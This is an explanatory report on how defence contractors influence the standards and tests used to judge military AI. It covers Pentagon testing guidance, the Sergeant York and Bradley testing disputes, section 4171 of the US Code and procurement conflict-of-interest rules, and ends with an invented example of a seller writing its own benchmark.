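# How defence contractors shape the standards by which military AI is judged

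## How does a military decide whether an AI system is good enough to use?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search imagery, to recognise targets and, more recently, to run software agents that carry out tasks by themselves. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) counted 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Before soldiers rely on such a system, somebody has to judge that it works well enough. That judgement rests on evaluation norms, which are any written or customary rules for deciding whether a system is good enough, such as a metric, a pass mark, a test method, a standard or a checklist.

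Officials write many of these standards. Companies that sell AI, simulation and training to the armed forces help shape others, and their sales depend on the results. These companies can take part from before a contract exists until after the product reaches the troops.

### From a stated need to a manual

The example in this section is hypothetical software that picks out vehicles in drone video. It resembles Maven, a Pentagon project dating from 2017 that detects and identifies objects in imagery and video. The steps below come from the United States, which has the fullest public record.

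When an intelligence unit collects more video than its analysts can watch, its service (the Army, say) decides whether to fund a solution. The Army then writes a requirement, which formally states what the product must do. Until 2025 a joint committee reviewed these documents under a process called JCIDS, which the Pentagon also used to set evaluation criteria for future programmes, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Ends JCIDS in Major Requirements Reform*. An August 2025 memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, began to dismantle JCIDS and made each service responsible for its own requirements. The Army therefore writes the requirement that testers will use to judge the software it wants.

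The Army might require software to find vehicles "as well as a trained analyst". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) warns that such comparisons are ambiguous, because they could refer to the best analyst or the average one, and to peak or typical performance. Someone has to replace the phrase with numbers, such as finding nine vehicles in ten with at most one false alarm per hour of video. Officials often ask companies what is achievable before choosing the numbers, so a seller can influence the pass mark.

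The programme office, the government team that runs the purchase, next draws up a contract that sets what the company is paid for and what the government may inspect. In the guidebook's example of how this can go wrong, a contract for a chemical-attack detector rewards only a high chance of detection. The developer will then train the system to avoid misses above all else, and false alarms may rise until nobody can use it.

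Developmental testing is done during design, often by or with the contractor, to find faults and check that the system meets its specifications. The company's engineers train the software on labelled clips and keep some back, typically 10 to 30 per cent, for a final check. The Pentagon suggests giving outside testers their own portion of the clips kept back. Strictly speaking, held-out test data is material that the developer never gets and so cannot fit a model to. Officials have a benchmark when they test several companies' products on the same fixed set of clips with the same scoring rule.

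When there isn't enough real footage of, for instance, armoured vehicles in snow, a simulator can supply artificial scenes. An official has to accredit the simulator first, which means formally deciding that it is close enough to reality for a stated purpose. At the end of this stage, the programme manager judges whether the software is ready for soldiers to try, with advice from testers.

Operational testing checks whether a system works when ordinary military users operate it under realistic combat conditions. For example, Army analysts work a shift with the software while other soldiers hide trucks under netting. A test agency within the service usually runs the trial. For major weapons, the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the plan and reports the results to Congress. That office also issued the procedures for testing AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101*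 (2024).

A modest software purchase may never come before that office. The Army could buy it through the middle-tier pathway, which is meant for rapid prototyping and fielding and skips many steps of a major weapons programme. In February 2026 the office had 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts on its oversight list, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). For the rest, the service that wants the product mostly judges for itself whether it succeeds.

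A senior acquisition official or commander then decides to field the software. Senior Pentagon officials also review weapons that choose and engage targets by themselves, once before development and again before fielding. The vehicle finder only points out vehicles, so it would probably not need these reviews.

Doctrine, an armed force's official teaching on how it fights and uses its equipment, comes last. Doctrine writers might tell analysts to watch all the video and use the software as an extra check, or to watch only the clips it flags. This choice changes how well the software must do in testing. Analysts who watch everything can still spot a vehicle that the software misses, but if they switch to watching only flagged clips, nobody will see it, and a miss rate that was tolerable before may no longer be.

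### Why a gun or a radar is easier

Testers can describe the limits of a howitzer in a few numbers: minimum and maximum range, precision, and rate of fire. Inside those limits its behaviour mostly changes smoothly, so they can fire at a handful of ranges and interpolate the rest. They can use physics to predict where its behaviour will change abruptly, such as near the speed of sound.

Most current AI systems are machine learning models, which learn a procedure from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. No theory predicts where such a model's output will change abruptly. The Department of Defense warns that failures may occur anywhere in the range of conditions, not only at the edges, and that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different output. Standard methods of spacing out test points therefore tend to make a model look more predictable than it is. The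 department's guidebook concludes that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components.

Choosing test data is a separate problem. A model trained to find vehicles in summer footage of desert roads may fail in a wet forest, and testing it on more desert footage will not reveal this. But if the test footage is very different from the training footage, the model can fail without testers learning much. Researchers are still studying how similar the two sets should be, and the Pentagon expects to rely on experts to judge how well the data match the battlefield.

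A company may retrain or replace its model after the trial, perhaps because the enemy has repainted its trucks or because a newer version is available. The trial score applies only to the version that was tested. Even an unchanged model can lose accuracy as real conditions become less like its training data, a problem known as drift.

Results also depend on the user. Some people trust a machine too much (automation bias) and others too little (algorithm aversion), and the same person may do both on different days. An analyst who accepts every flag will get different results from one who ignores them all, even with identical software. The Pentagon advises assessing user training with representative troops rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews.

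*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), a paper in a testing association's journal, argues that many methods from AI research suit defence purchases poorly because one organisation develops the system and another, in government, tests it. A researcher who built a model can examine its inner workings, but a government tester may have access only to what the contract provides.

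Little of this is disputed internationally. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices that experts from the United States, China, India and Europe agreed to recommend, including continual testing and the use of test data from conditions close to real operations. In that summary, none of the practices specifies who should write the tests or how far the developer may take part.

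### What the February 2025 guidebook asks for

The guidebook gives government test teams advice on developmental testing, not orders. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), staff of the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, said in their presentation *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* that the Pentagon's instructions and manuals set the requirements and guidebooks add detail. They also invited their audience to express interest in working on the guidebook's second version.

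The Department of Defense arranges its questions in four steps, and lets each programme pick those that apply.

1. Evaluate the data. Do they cover the conditions in which the system will work? Are the labels right, has anyone tampered with the data, and can the developer defend the way it divided them into training and test sets?
2. Evaluate the model. Does it do much worse on test data than on training data? How does it respond to small changes in input, and how bad is its worst performance as well as its average?
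3. Evaluate the whole system, with its users. Can operators tell when to trust it, notice when it misbehaves and stop it?
4. Keep measuring after fielding, and decide beforehand what degree of drift should trigger retraining.

For software that sorts images, the second step involves some arithmetic. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Precision is the share of the software's alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real vehicles that it finds. A popular combined score, F1, is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. Take three invented versions of the vehicle finder and 10,000 video frames, of which 100 show a vehicle:

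| Version | Vehicles found | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 90 | 400 | 95.9% | 18% | 90% | 0.31 |
| Cautious | 60 | 20 | 99.4% | 75% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Silent (never raises an alarm) | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | undefined | 0% | 0 |

Software that does nothing scores higher on accuracy than the eager version. The cautious version easily scores highest on F1, but a commander who fears one hidden missile launcher might well prefer the eager version and accept the 400 false alarms. No formula can settle which version is better, so the Pentagon wants testers to find out which measure the developer trained the model to maximise and check it against what the troops need. It considers a wrong metric potentially worse than none.

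The contractor holds much of the evidence for these checks. The developer chooses the type of model and the training objective, prepares the data, and writes the "data cards" and "model cards" that summarise the data and the model. Government testers do not normally take part in training. In early development, according to the guidebook, the data scientists who prepare the data will be "heavily involved in, if not solely responsible for" testing those same data. Independent government testing is supposed to take place at the same time, in close consultation with these data scientists, but the contract has to provide for it.

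The contract may well not give testers access to the training data or the model, because standard clauses on "data" and "software" can leave them out. The default under ordinary procurement rules is that the government will not pay for data, and companies may also guard the artificial data they generate as a trade secret. Without access, testers have to judge the complete system from outside and look for the kinds of failure that machine learning is prone to. The guidebook suggests having testers explain early to the programme office how much time and money each piece of information would save, and perhaps inviting bids at different levels of openness. That is sensible advice, but the military would still have to bargain with the seller for access to the evidence.

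Some norms did not exist when the guidebook appeared. Pentagon policy calls for accreditation of machine learning models and their data, as it does for simulations, but leaves the procedures to the services and agencies. They had published none for models. The guidebook contains a short introduction to generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, with more promised for a later edition.

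### The firms and the public bodies

Several kinds of company could have a stake in the vehicle finder. An established arms maker such as Lockheed Martin might build it into a drone. A simulation and training company such as CAE could supply artificial scenes or teach the analysts. Newer AI companies such as Palantir and Anduril might sell the software itself. Frontier AI laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the most capable general-purpose models. Consultancies such as Booz Allen Hamilton sell advice and staff to the government offices that buy such systems. One product can involve several of these kinds of company. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) recount in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

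Within government, programme offices and the services' test organisations do most of the day-to-day judging of AI systems. The operational test office is more separate from the buyers, but it has shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts there in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026 (Military Times puts the starting figure at 126). The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025.

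The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) buys and promotes AI and also issues guidance on testing it. Officials told GAO that its responsible AI division is supposed to speed adoption by building trust through rigorous testing, while also streamlining policy barriers. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. Since August 2025 the CDAO has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose department also published the developmental testing guidebook.

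Federally funded research centres supply much of the expertise. These are non-profit bodies, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses and MITRE, that work for the government under limits on commercial business. Their staff also help to write trust frameworks, which list the properties an AI system must show, such as reliability or traceability, and the evidence that counts for each. Jin and Kapusta (2025), one at the Pentagon and the other at MITRE, proposed a process of this type, in which a programme makes explicit claims about a system and backs them with evidence. The Pentagon's ethical principles require AI to be traceable, reliable and governable. Measurable tests for such principles are not well established, according to the department's guidebook, so whoever develops the tests will decide much of what the principles mean in practice.

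### Conflict of interest and bias

Suppose the company that sells the vehicle finder also supplies the video for its test. The company has a conflict of interest from the day it accepts the job, because it has a stake in the result and can affect it. The conflict comes from the company's position, so it exists even if the company picks the hardest footage it owns, and anyone can establish it by reading the contracts.

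Bias is a systematic push of the result in one direction, and it has to be demonstrated. Suppose the software finds 92 per cent of vehicles in the company's footage and 70 per cent in footage that Army testers shot. The gap is suspicious, but the Army may have filmed in worse weather. If three rival products lose only five points between the same two sets of footage, the weather no longer explains the gap, and there is a strong case that the company's test favoured its own product. Making that case requires both the Army's footage and the rivals' results.

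A test can be biased without a conflict of interest, and a conflict of interest can exist without biasing the test. An Army tester with no stake in the sale may use only summer footage because the archive has nothing else, which favours any product trained on summer footage. Conflicts of interest also arise within the military. The service that asked for the software wants it to succeed, and a programme manager who is behind schedule has reason to welcome an easy test.

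The word "bias" also has narrower uses in this field. It can mean a model's unequal treatment of groups of people or users' excessive trust in machines. US procurement law uses the term "biased ground rules" for a conflict of interest in which a firm helps set the terms of a competition or test in which it has a stake, whether or not those terms turn out to be skewed.

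## What happened in earlier weapons programmes when the maker influenced the test?

Military AI is too new to have a long record of disputed tests, but two US Army weapons of the 1980s have one because congressional auditors followed both for years. Ford Aerospace helped test its own anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, and the Army then judged the results generously. The manufacturer hardly appears in the dispute over the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry. The Army itself wanted a good result, and it argued with officials elsewhere in the Pentagon.

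### The Sergeant York

The Army started the Sergeant York programme in 1977 to protect its tanks and forward troops from helicopters and low-flying attack aircraft. The gun had twin 40-millimetre cannon on an old tank chassis, with a radar to find targets and a computer to aim. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion, and it wanted them quickly. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), it gave Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics 29 months to build competing prototypes and largely left them alone. Officials met each company for two days every quarter and otherwise relied on the companies' own reports. The Army set 12 firm requirements but let each company trade away any of 43 others to save money, so the makers decided part of what the gun had to do. Ford, for example, left out night vision.

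Ford won the contract in May 1981. The Army could order guns in three yearly batches at prices already agreed, but it had to decide on each batch by a set date, regardless of test results. It ordered the first batch in May 1982, although a test the previous winter had not shown that Ford had corrected all the prototype's faults. GAO credited the fixed prices with controlling costs, but found that they also pushed officials to keep production on schedule, since a delay could mean losing the favourable prices.

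The Army's test agencies had planned to spend seven months checking the reliability and durability of the Sergeant York gun. The Army postponed the start so that Ford could upgrade the prototype, but the agencies declared it unfit for testing after three attempts to show that it was ready. Ford and the Army's project manager then ran a smaller version of the test together. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) pointed out that agencies independent of the project manager normally do this work. The project manager, who was also the gun's advocate, seemed to be the only person left who knew enough to assess it, according to auditors quoted in Major Michael Ditton's case study in a Department of the Army legal journal (1988).

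Henry Connor (1984), a senior GAO official, told a Senate committee that Ford had tested a production gun against 26 contract specifications and judged that it met 18. The unresolved specifications included reaction time and the chance of hitting an aircraft that did not manoeuvre. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had ordered a more realistic trial, which lasted five days in July 1984. The Army's operational test agency ran it, while Ford maintained and repaired the guns and processed the data. The trial settled little because the conditions were still artificial and the numbers were small.

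In the decisive tests of 1985, the Army first measured the gun against its contract. The gun met 141 of the 163 specifications tested, and Army evaluators considered seven of the misses particularly significant. The power system, for example, ran for 36 hours between breakdowns instead of the required 260. Ford had given an unusually broad warranty, but it covered only these specifications, measured under controlled conditions. A gun could therefore have met every specification under warranty and still failed in battle.

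From April to June the Army staged mock battles, which yielded 51 valid half-hour trials. To pass, the Sergeant York had to reduce a force's losses to air attack by 27 to 36 per cent compared with the Vulcan, the Army's older gun. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command had set that requirement before the trials. Four groups evaluated the results.

| Evaluator | Evidence it relied on | Verdict |
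|---|---|---|
| Army experimentation centre | Mainly 1,200 or more chances to engage aircraft | Ineffective |
| Army operational test agency | The trials, leaving some out | Met the pass mark, but broke down too often |
| Office of the Secretary of the Army | The trials | Significantly better than the Vulcan |
| Pentagon's operational test office | The data the Army had evaluated | Did not adequately protect the force; unsuitable for combat |

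The experimentation centre counted individual chances to engage because it thought the trials were too few and too varied to support a conclusion. The Army's test agency left out trials in which it judged that the aircraft posed no threat. That reason is defensible, but leaving them out made a small sample smaller, and the agency belonged to the service that wanted the gun. The agency acknowledged that the pass mark had limitations, but the Secretary of the Army's office, which issued the Army's official position, did not.

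The Pentagon denied that the verdict had improved as it moved up the Army. It told GAO that the centre's report was never meant to be final and that later evaluators had more and better data. This may explain why the Army's evaluators disagreed with one another, but it does less to explain why the Pentagon's own test office, with the same data, sided with the centre. Time quoted the office's director, Jack Krings, as concluding that the gun "as tested" was not operationally effective at protecting friendly forces.

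Weinberger accepted that verdict and cancelled the programme in August 1985, after Ford had delivered 64 guns. The Army had spent $1.8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985).

Ford Aerospace delivered immature prototypes, tested its own product and handled data from a government trial. Ditton cites press reports that at least six Army officers, four of them lieutenant generals, retired to work for the company during the procurement, and that it hired the former director of the 1980 competitive tests soon after winning the production contract. These appointments created conflicts of interest, though they do not prove that anybody biased a test. But the Army decided which trials counted, set the final pass mark and placed the orders.

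### A test office outside the services

Before 1983 each service planned, ran, evaluated and reported its own operational tests. In the late 1960s critics complained that the testers often answered to the organisations developing the weapons. Congress began to require reports of operational test results in 1971, and the Pentagon told the services to give testing to commands independent of the developers, though those commands still belonged to the services.

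The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998) gives a deliberately simplified account of programme managers' incentives. Managers earn promotion by getting a weapon to its next milestone or into full production, so they tend to treat faults as things to fix later. They also have a reason to keep bad news from Congress if it could delay or end the programme. A manager need not be dishonest to act this way, and may know that a fault is easy to fix but reasonably fear that legislators will not believe it. A programme in serious trouble may also have the least money for operational testing, because development has used it up.

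Congress created the operational test office in 1983 largely because it recognised this incentive to conceal. By law, a major weapon may not enter full production until the office's director has reported to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The office judged the Sergeant York's 1985 tests, but it was created too late to influence the original decision to produce the weapon.

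A 1987 GAO audit, which the National Research Council summarises, found that in its early years the office had largely succeeded in improving test plans, to which the services had traditionally paid little attention. But its staff watched too few tests in person, and many of its supposedly independent reports copied passages word for word from the services' documents. The office accepted these findings and blamed a shortage of staff, an explanation that is relevant again now that the office has shrunk.

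Ten years later GAO strongly endorsed the office's independent reviews, and by 1998 the office relied less on the services' reports. The audits are good evidence that outside supervision improved the planning and reporting of tests, but weaker evidence about how many bad weapons it stopped.

### The Bradley

The Bradley carries soldiers together with fuel, ammunition and anti-tank missiles, so what happens inside it after a hit matters. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) reports that the Pentagon often bought weapons when it had only computer estimates of such effects. The most common figure, the probability that a hit destroys the target, rested mainly on engineers' subjective judgement, and many of its users did not know this.

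In 1984 the Pentagon began a programme of firing Soviet munitions at American equipment loaded for combat. Testers call a target "full-up" when it has fuel, ammunition and hydraulic fluid on board, and "inert" when it does not. Inert targets are cheaper and can show where a shell penetrates, but they cannot show directly whether the vehicle will explode.

In the 1985 tests, the Army fired 68 shots at Bradleys and their components, but only ten at a fully loaded vehicle. According to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986), the Pentagon official who monitored the tests reported that the Army had avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas. GAO itself concluded that the Army had set conditions that made the vehicle look less vulnerable and had left expected casualties out of its report.

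Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, sided with the critics in this dispute. He and General Maxwell Thurman, the Army's vice chief of staff, testified at the same House subcommittee hearing in January 1986. A text reposted as *Regarding Bradley Fighting Vehicle* (2023) gives Thurman's reply. Thurman pointed out that the Pentagon had approved the test plan and that both Pentagon officials and GAO had watched the firing. The Army already knew that certain shots would destroy the vehicle and saw no need to fire them. Thurman thought random shots could not produce "predictable, usable data".

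One critic, Joe Burniece of the non-profit Project on Military Procurement, told Stars and Stripes (1986) that the important question was how often a Bradley would blow up when hit in combat. An Army spokesman answered that the Army already knew the vehicle would blow up if fired at randomly. Joseph Navarro, the Pentagon's director of testing, also defended the Army's method as a systematic way to find and reduce weak points.

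Aimed and random shots test different things. Suppose that 30 per cent of hits in battle would set off the ammunition (the figure is invented). Gunners who avoid the ammunition may see no explosions however often they fire. Ten random shots would very probably cause at least one, since the chance of none is 0.7 to the power of ten, or about 3 per cent. But ten shots are too few to measure the danger well. If three caused explosions, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7 to 65 per cent.

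Random firing gives an unbiased estimate but needs many expensive vehicles, while engineers learn more per shot from aimed firing. GAO concluded that nobody could settle how to choose the shots without first deciding whether an unbiased estimate or engineering knowledge mattered more. The Army had a good case for using aimed shots to improve the Bradley, but a poor one for using them to reassure Congress about how the vehicle would fare in combat.

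The two sides also disagreed about the results of individual shots. After shot 38, the Pentagon's analyst counted five casualties and the Army counted three, partly because they differed on whether a ruptured eardrum made a soldier a casualty. Thurman cited a fellow general who had ruptured an eardrum in Vietnam, kept fighting and won a medal.

The Army argued more broadly that armour alone does not keep a vehicle safe. Major General Edwin Burba, who commanded the infantry school, compared the Bradley to the F-15 fighter, which is highly vulnerable to anything that hits it but survives through speed, agility and tactics. This was a serious point, but if the Bradley's safety depended on doctrine as well as design, the doctrine needed testing too. GAO recommended new operational tests to find out how far the Army's tactics made up for the vehicle's weakness.

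A second round of firing began in March 1986, but the Army suspended it during another disagreement with the Pentagon, according to GAO's November report, also titled *Bradley Vehicle* (1986). Production continued, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that the Army would have bought more than 5,000 of a planned 6,882 vehicles by the time the tests were due to finish in 1988.

By August 1987 Congress had extended the principle to weapons still in development, requiring realistic live-fire tests on complete, fully loaded systems before a new weapon could go beyond a low initial rate of production. It also made the services supply the targets, a shortage of which had delayed the earlier programme. Fully loaded tests had already produced results that nobody predicted. GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance*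 records that the Army decided to rearrange the ammunition inside the vehicle because of the test results.

### Ways to make a test easier

The simplest way to influence a test is to use an easy target. Gregg Easterbrook's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (Washington Monthly, 1984) reports that the target drones flew in straight lines in the 1980 competition for the contract to build the Sergeant York gun, also known as DIVAD. The general in charge told Easterbrook that the gun would of course miss a target that manoeuvred. An aide said the Army had determined that Russian aircraft would not take evasive action. A test built on that assumption could not expose the gun's weakness against manoeuvring targets. For the vehicle-finding software, the equivalent would be footage in which every truck stands in the open.

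In the July 1984 trial, the gun's radar, which detects movement, could not find a stationary helicopter drone. Testers attached a device to the drone to strengthen its radar reflection, and eventually needed four. To justify this, the Army said Soviet helicopters were larger than the drone, but a Pentagon radar expert told Easterbrook that the boost was many times what the size difference required.

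Easterbrook was hostile to the programme, and some of the article is doubtful. It describes a test against a single drone, without jamming, whereas Connor told senators that the gun had hit moving targets and had tracked several aircraft under electronic interference. When the Army released film of the 1985 tests, some other reporters wrongly concluded that the Army had blown up the drones from the ground to fake hits. Ditton, relying on an eyewitness, writes that the gun did hit the drones and that a safety officer then destroyed them.

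Testers can also choose gentle conditions or postpone harsh ones. The Army scheduled the Sergeant York's cold-weather and durability tests for after production had begun. When testers put a prototype in a cold chamber, its computer behaved erratically below 25°F (−4°C). In the July 1984 trial, the troops lacked full training, established tactics and spare parts, and some in the Army doubted whether it counted as an operational test. Those gaps could have worsened the gun's results as well as improved them, so an unrealistic test does not always favour the maker.

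Deciding which data count gives a maker more room to influence the result. By most accounts, General Dynamics' gun hit 19 targets in 1980 and Ford's hit nine. Ditton, repeating Easterbrook's account, writes that an Army laboratory then counted nearby explosions of Ford's shells as hits but disqualified those of General Dynamics because the fuse was not a regulation type. Deciding which data count is a routine part of testing. The National Research Council describes "scoring conferences" at which six to eight people, including the programme manager's representatives, decide whether a possible failure should count.

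A buyer can even reject the standard after the weapon fails to meet it. The contract required the Sergeant York to react to a target within eight seconds. In figures that Congress received in 1984, it took 10 to 11 seconds against hovering helicopters and 11 to 19 against aeroplanes. Senior Army officers then called the eight-second requirement unrepresentative of the modern battlefield. They may have been right, but by then they had a strong incentive to say so.

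Wording can hide a poor result without changing any data. In one reliability test, the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds from the gun and drive it 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds, and the gun broke down so often that it travelled less than 300 miles. Connor told the Senate committee that the data sheet for Congress recorded only that the Army had conducted fewer events than planned.

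The Pentagon's inspector general found a similar problem in the decision to start production. The review board that met in May 1982 needed operational test data, which did not yet exist. Officials presented developmental test results in a way that made them look operational. The complete data became available in November, six months after the Army ordered the first guns.

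## What does US law forbid contractors to do in testing, and how much military AI does it cover?

Ford Aerospace processed the data from the July 1984 trial of its Sergeant York. US law would now forbid a manufacturer to do this in the operational test of a major weapon. The ban is in section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Congress enacted the section in 1989 and had amended it 14 times by the end of 2021. Separate rules on contractors' conflicts of interest cover ordinary federal purchasing. Much military AI reaches the troops by routes to which the ban, the conflict-of-interest rules, or both do not apply.

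### Section 4171, clause by clause

Under clause (a), a major weapon programme cannot move from its first small batches, known as low-rate initial production, to full production until it has completed an initial operational test, though the weapon does not have to pass.

Under clause (b), the test cannot begin until the director of the operational test office has approved the plan in writing, including its budget. In the report that follows, the director judges only "the items or components actually tested". Congress must receive the same report as the defense secretary, who may attach comments. The secretary can still approve full production after a damning report, though Congress will know about it. If the Pentagon sends a weapon into operational use before the full-production decision, the director must report as soon as practicable afterwards. Limiting the report to what was "actually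 tested" is awkward for AI, because a company may retrain its model after the test and nothing in the section then requires another one.

Clause (c) lets the director decide how many copies of a major weapon the Pentagon must buy for testing. This matters for missiles but hardly at all for software.

Clause (d) bars employees of "the contractor for the system being tested" from involvement in the conduct of a major programme's operational test. The exception is that they may operate, maintain or support the system in the test if the defense secretary plans for the contractor's staff to do so in combat. This makes sense for a gun that its makers will repair in the field, because a test without them would be unrealistic. For AI, the exception could be wide. A company that plans to keep engineers beside the users to adjust the software could have them there during the test too. The test would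 then measure the software plus the engineers' help, which is fair only if the troops will have that help in war.

Under clause (e), the director may not hire a firm to advise on testing a system if the firm took part in developing, producing or testing it for a service, a defence agency or another Pentagon contractor. The director can waive this restriction by determining in writing that safeguards are sufficient to keep the advice impartial, and the Pentagon's inspector general reviews every waiver.

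The same clause bars a contractor that helped to develop, produce or test a system from being involved "in any way" in setting the criteria for data collection, performance assessment or evaluation in the system's operational test. This is the section's strictest rule on evaluation norms, and the director's power to grant waivers does not cover it. In 1992 Congress added an exception for firms that had only tested the system for the federal government. Without it, a laboratory that had run early trials for the Army could not help plan later ones, even if it had no part in building the system.

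A programme pays for its own test under clause (f), so a troubled programme may have little money left for testing. The director can refuse to approve a plan if its budget is too small.

Clause (g) requires the director's annual report to describe each waiver, but according to a note in the code, the duty to submit this report to Congress ended in December 2021. The inspector general's reports must still assess the waivers.

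Finally, under clause (h), a programme cannot meet the condition in clause (a) with an assessment based "exclusively" on computer modelling, simulation or a review of documents. Simulation may still supply most of the evidence if there is also a field test.

Some of this wording is hard to apply to AI. Clause (d) covers major programmes that buy a weapon system, and software that drafts plans or sorts intelligence may not count as a weapon system. The clause also mentions only the contractor for the system. If an arms maker sells the Army a drone that runs an AI laboratory's model, the arms maker's staff must keep out of the test, but it is less clear whether the laboratory's staff must too.

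Clause (e) is broader on this point, because it expressly includes firms that worked for another contractor. But it refers to work done "for" the military or its contractors, so a company that built a commercial product with its own money could argue that it never developed anything for the military. The ban on setting criteria does not mention major programmes either, but smaller programmes may well be exempt, because "the operational test and evaluation" it refers to is probably the test that clause (a) requires.

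### Conflicts of interest in ordinary purchasing

Section 4171 is almost entirely about operational tests. When a company helps with an earlier test or with the terms of a competition, the relevant rules are those on organisational conflicts of interest in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary government contracts. For decades they stood in its subpart 9.5. GAO, which hears complaints from losing bidders as well as auditing agencies, sorted these conflicts into three groups in a 1995 decision, *Aetna Government Health Plans*:

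- **Unequal access to information.** A firm learns something in one government contract that helps it to win another, such as a rival's test scores.
- **Biased ground rules.** A firm helps set terms that could favour it, for example by drafting the specification for a contract it hopes to win.
- **Impaired objectivity.** A firm gives the government advice or judgements that could affect its own business, for example by evaluating its own product or a competitor's.

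The contracting officer, who signs for the government, must look for such conflicts before awarding a contract and avoid, neutralise or mitigate the significant ones. A firewall can deal with unequal access by keeping staff who see rivals' secrets away from those who write bids. GAO has found that firewalls do little about impaired objectivity, because staff on both sides work for the same company. An agency can also waive the rules if it determines that applying them would not be in the government's interest.

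The rule against biased ground rules has exceptions that suit technology companies. Normally, a firm that writes the statement of work for a competition may not supply the product. Under subpart 9.5 it could do so if it had helped develop and design the product, or if other contractors had helped write the statement. Firms could also help agencies prepare specifications as representatives of their industry, under government supervision. The drafters accepted that developers would design around what they already knew, and considered the resulting advantage unavoidable rather than unfair. This is a reasonable approach to choosing who builds a product, but it is less convincing when the developer's knowledge also shapes the test.

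In December 2022 Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act. The act gave the council that maintains the regulation 18 months to define the conflicts, provide examples and update the standard contract clauses, but it contains no new list of forbidden jobs. The council missed the deadline and proposed new text in January 2025.

Three months later President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole regulation to remove most provisions that no statute requires. Agencies began adopting the rewritten parts through temporary "deviations" before formal rulemaking. An executive order cannot repeal the 2022 act, so the rewrite may shorten or move the conflict-of-interest rules but cannot lawfully omit the subject. The exceptions in subpart 9.5 are less secure, because the act does not spell them out. Anyone judging a particular contract has to check which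 text the agency was using when it invited bids.

### An invented seller writes a benchmark

Planwright, an invented company, sells software that plans how to move a brigade, including its routes, fuel and timings. The Army pays Planwright to write a benchmark for such software. The company delivers 500 planning problems and a scoring rule that rewards fast movement more than fuel economy. Its own software produces plans that move the brigade quickly but use a lot of fuel.

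Whether this is legal depends mostly on how the Army uses the benchmark. The last column below follows the long-standing text of subpart 9.5.

| The Army uses the benchmark to | Section 4171 | Procurement conflict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Set the pass mark in the operational test of Planwright's product, within a major weapon programme | Barred, with no waiver | Impaired objectivity |
| Set the pass mark in the operational test of a rival's product | Apparently allowed, if Planwright never worked on that product | Impaired objectivity, so safeguards needed |
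| Check a product during developmental testing | Not covered | Impaired objectivity if Planwright has a stake in the result |
| Choose the winner of a competition that Planwright enters | Not covered | Biased ground rules; Planwright normally excluded, unless an exception or waiver applies |

The second row is odd because section 4171 stops a company from setting the criteria for a system it helped build, but does not stop it from doing so for a direct competitor's system, where its interest in the result is just as strong. Planwright could write criteria that a rival's product would fail, and the procurement rules would be the only obstacle.

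Both sets of rules allow Planwright to test its own product during development, give the Army the results and suggest planning problems at a meeting with other companies. If the Army lets Planwright score rivals' software, the company will see how their products work, but a firewall and confidentiality agreements may be enough to deal with that.

The law is least clear when the test takes place long after the benchmark was written or is run by a different office. Suppose the CDAO commissions the benchmark as a general tool, and two years later an Army programme adopts it for an operational test of Planwright's product. An Army official chose the criteria, but Planwright wrote them. The phrase "in any way" in clause (e) may be broad enough to cover this, though Planwright could argue that it did not help establish the criteria for that test. Subpart 9.5 covered material that led "directly,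 predictably, and without delay" to a statement of work, so a two-year gap might put the benchmark outside it.

If Planwright had written the benchmark unpaid and published it, the procurement rules would constrain the company even less, because the Army would have no contract for the work. But the scoring rule would favour Planwright's product just as much.

Enforcement is another weakness. In a competition, a losing bidder has a reason to complain to GAO, though GAO expects "hard facts" rather than suspicion. When the Army uses a benchmark only to decide whether a product it has already bought is good enough, there may be no losing bidder to complain.

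### AI that arrives by other routes

Whether a programme counts as major depends mainly on its cost, which is a poor guide to how important its AI is. Software that recommends targets may cost far less than the aircraft that attack them. A military service can still run its own tests on such software, but section 4171 might not stop the seller from writing the test criteria.

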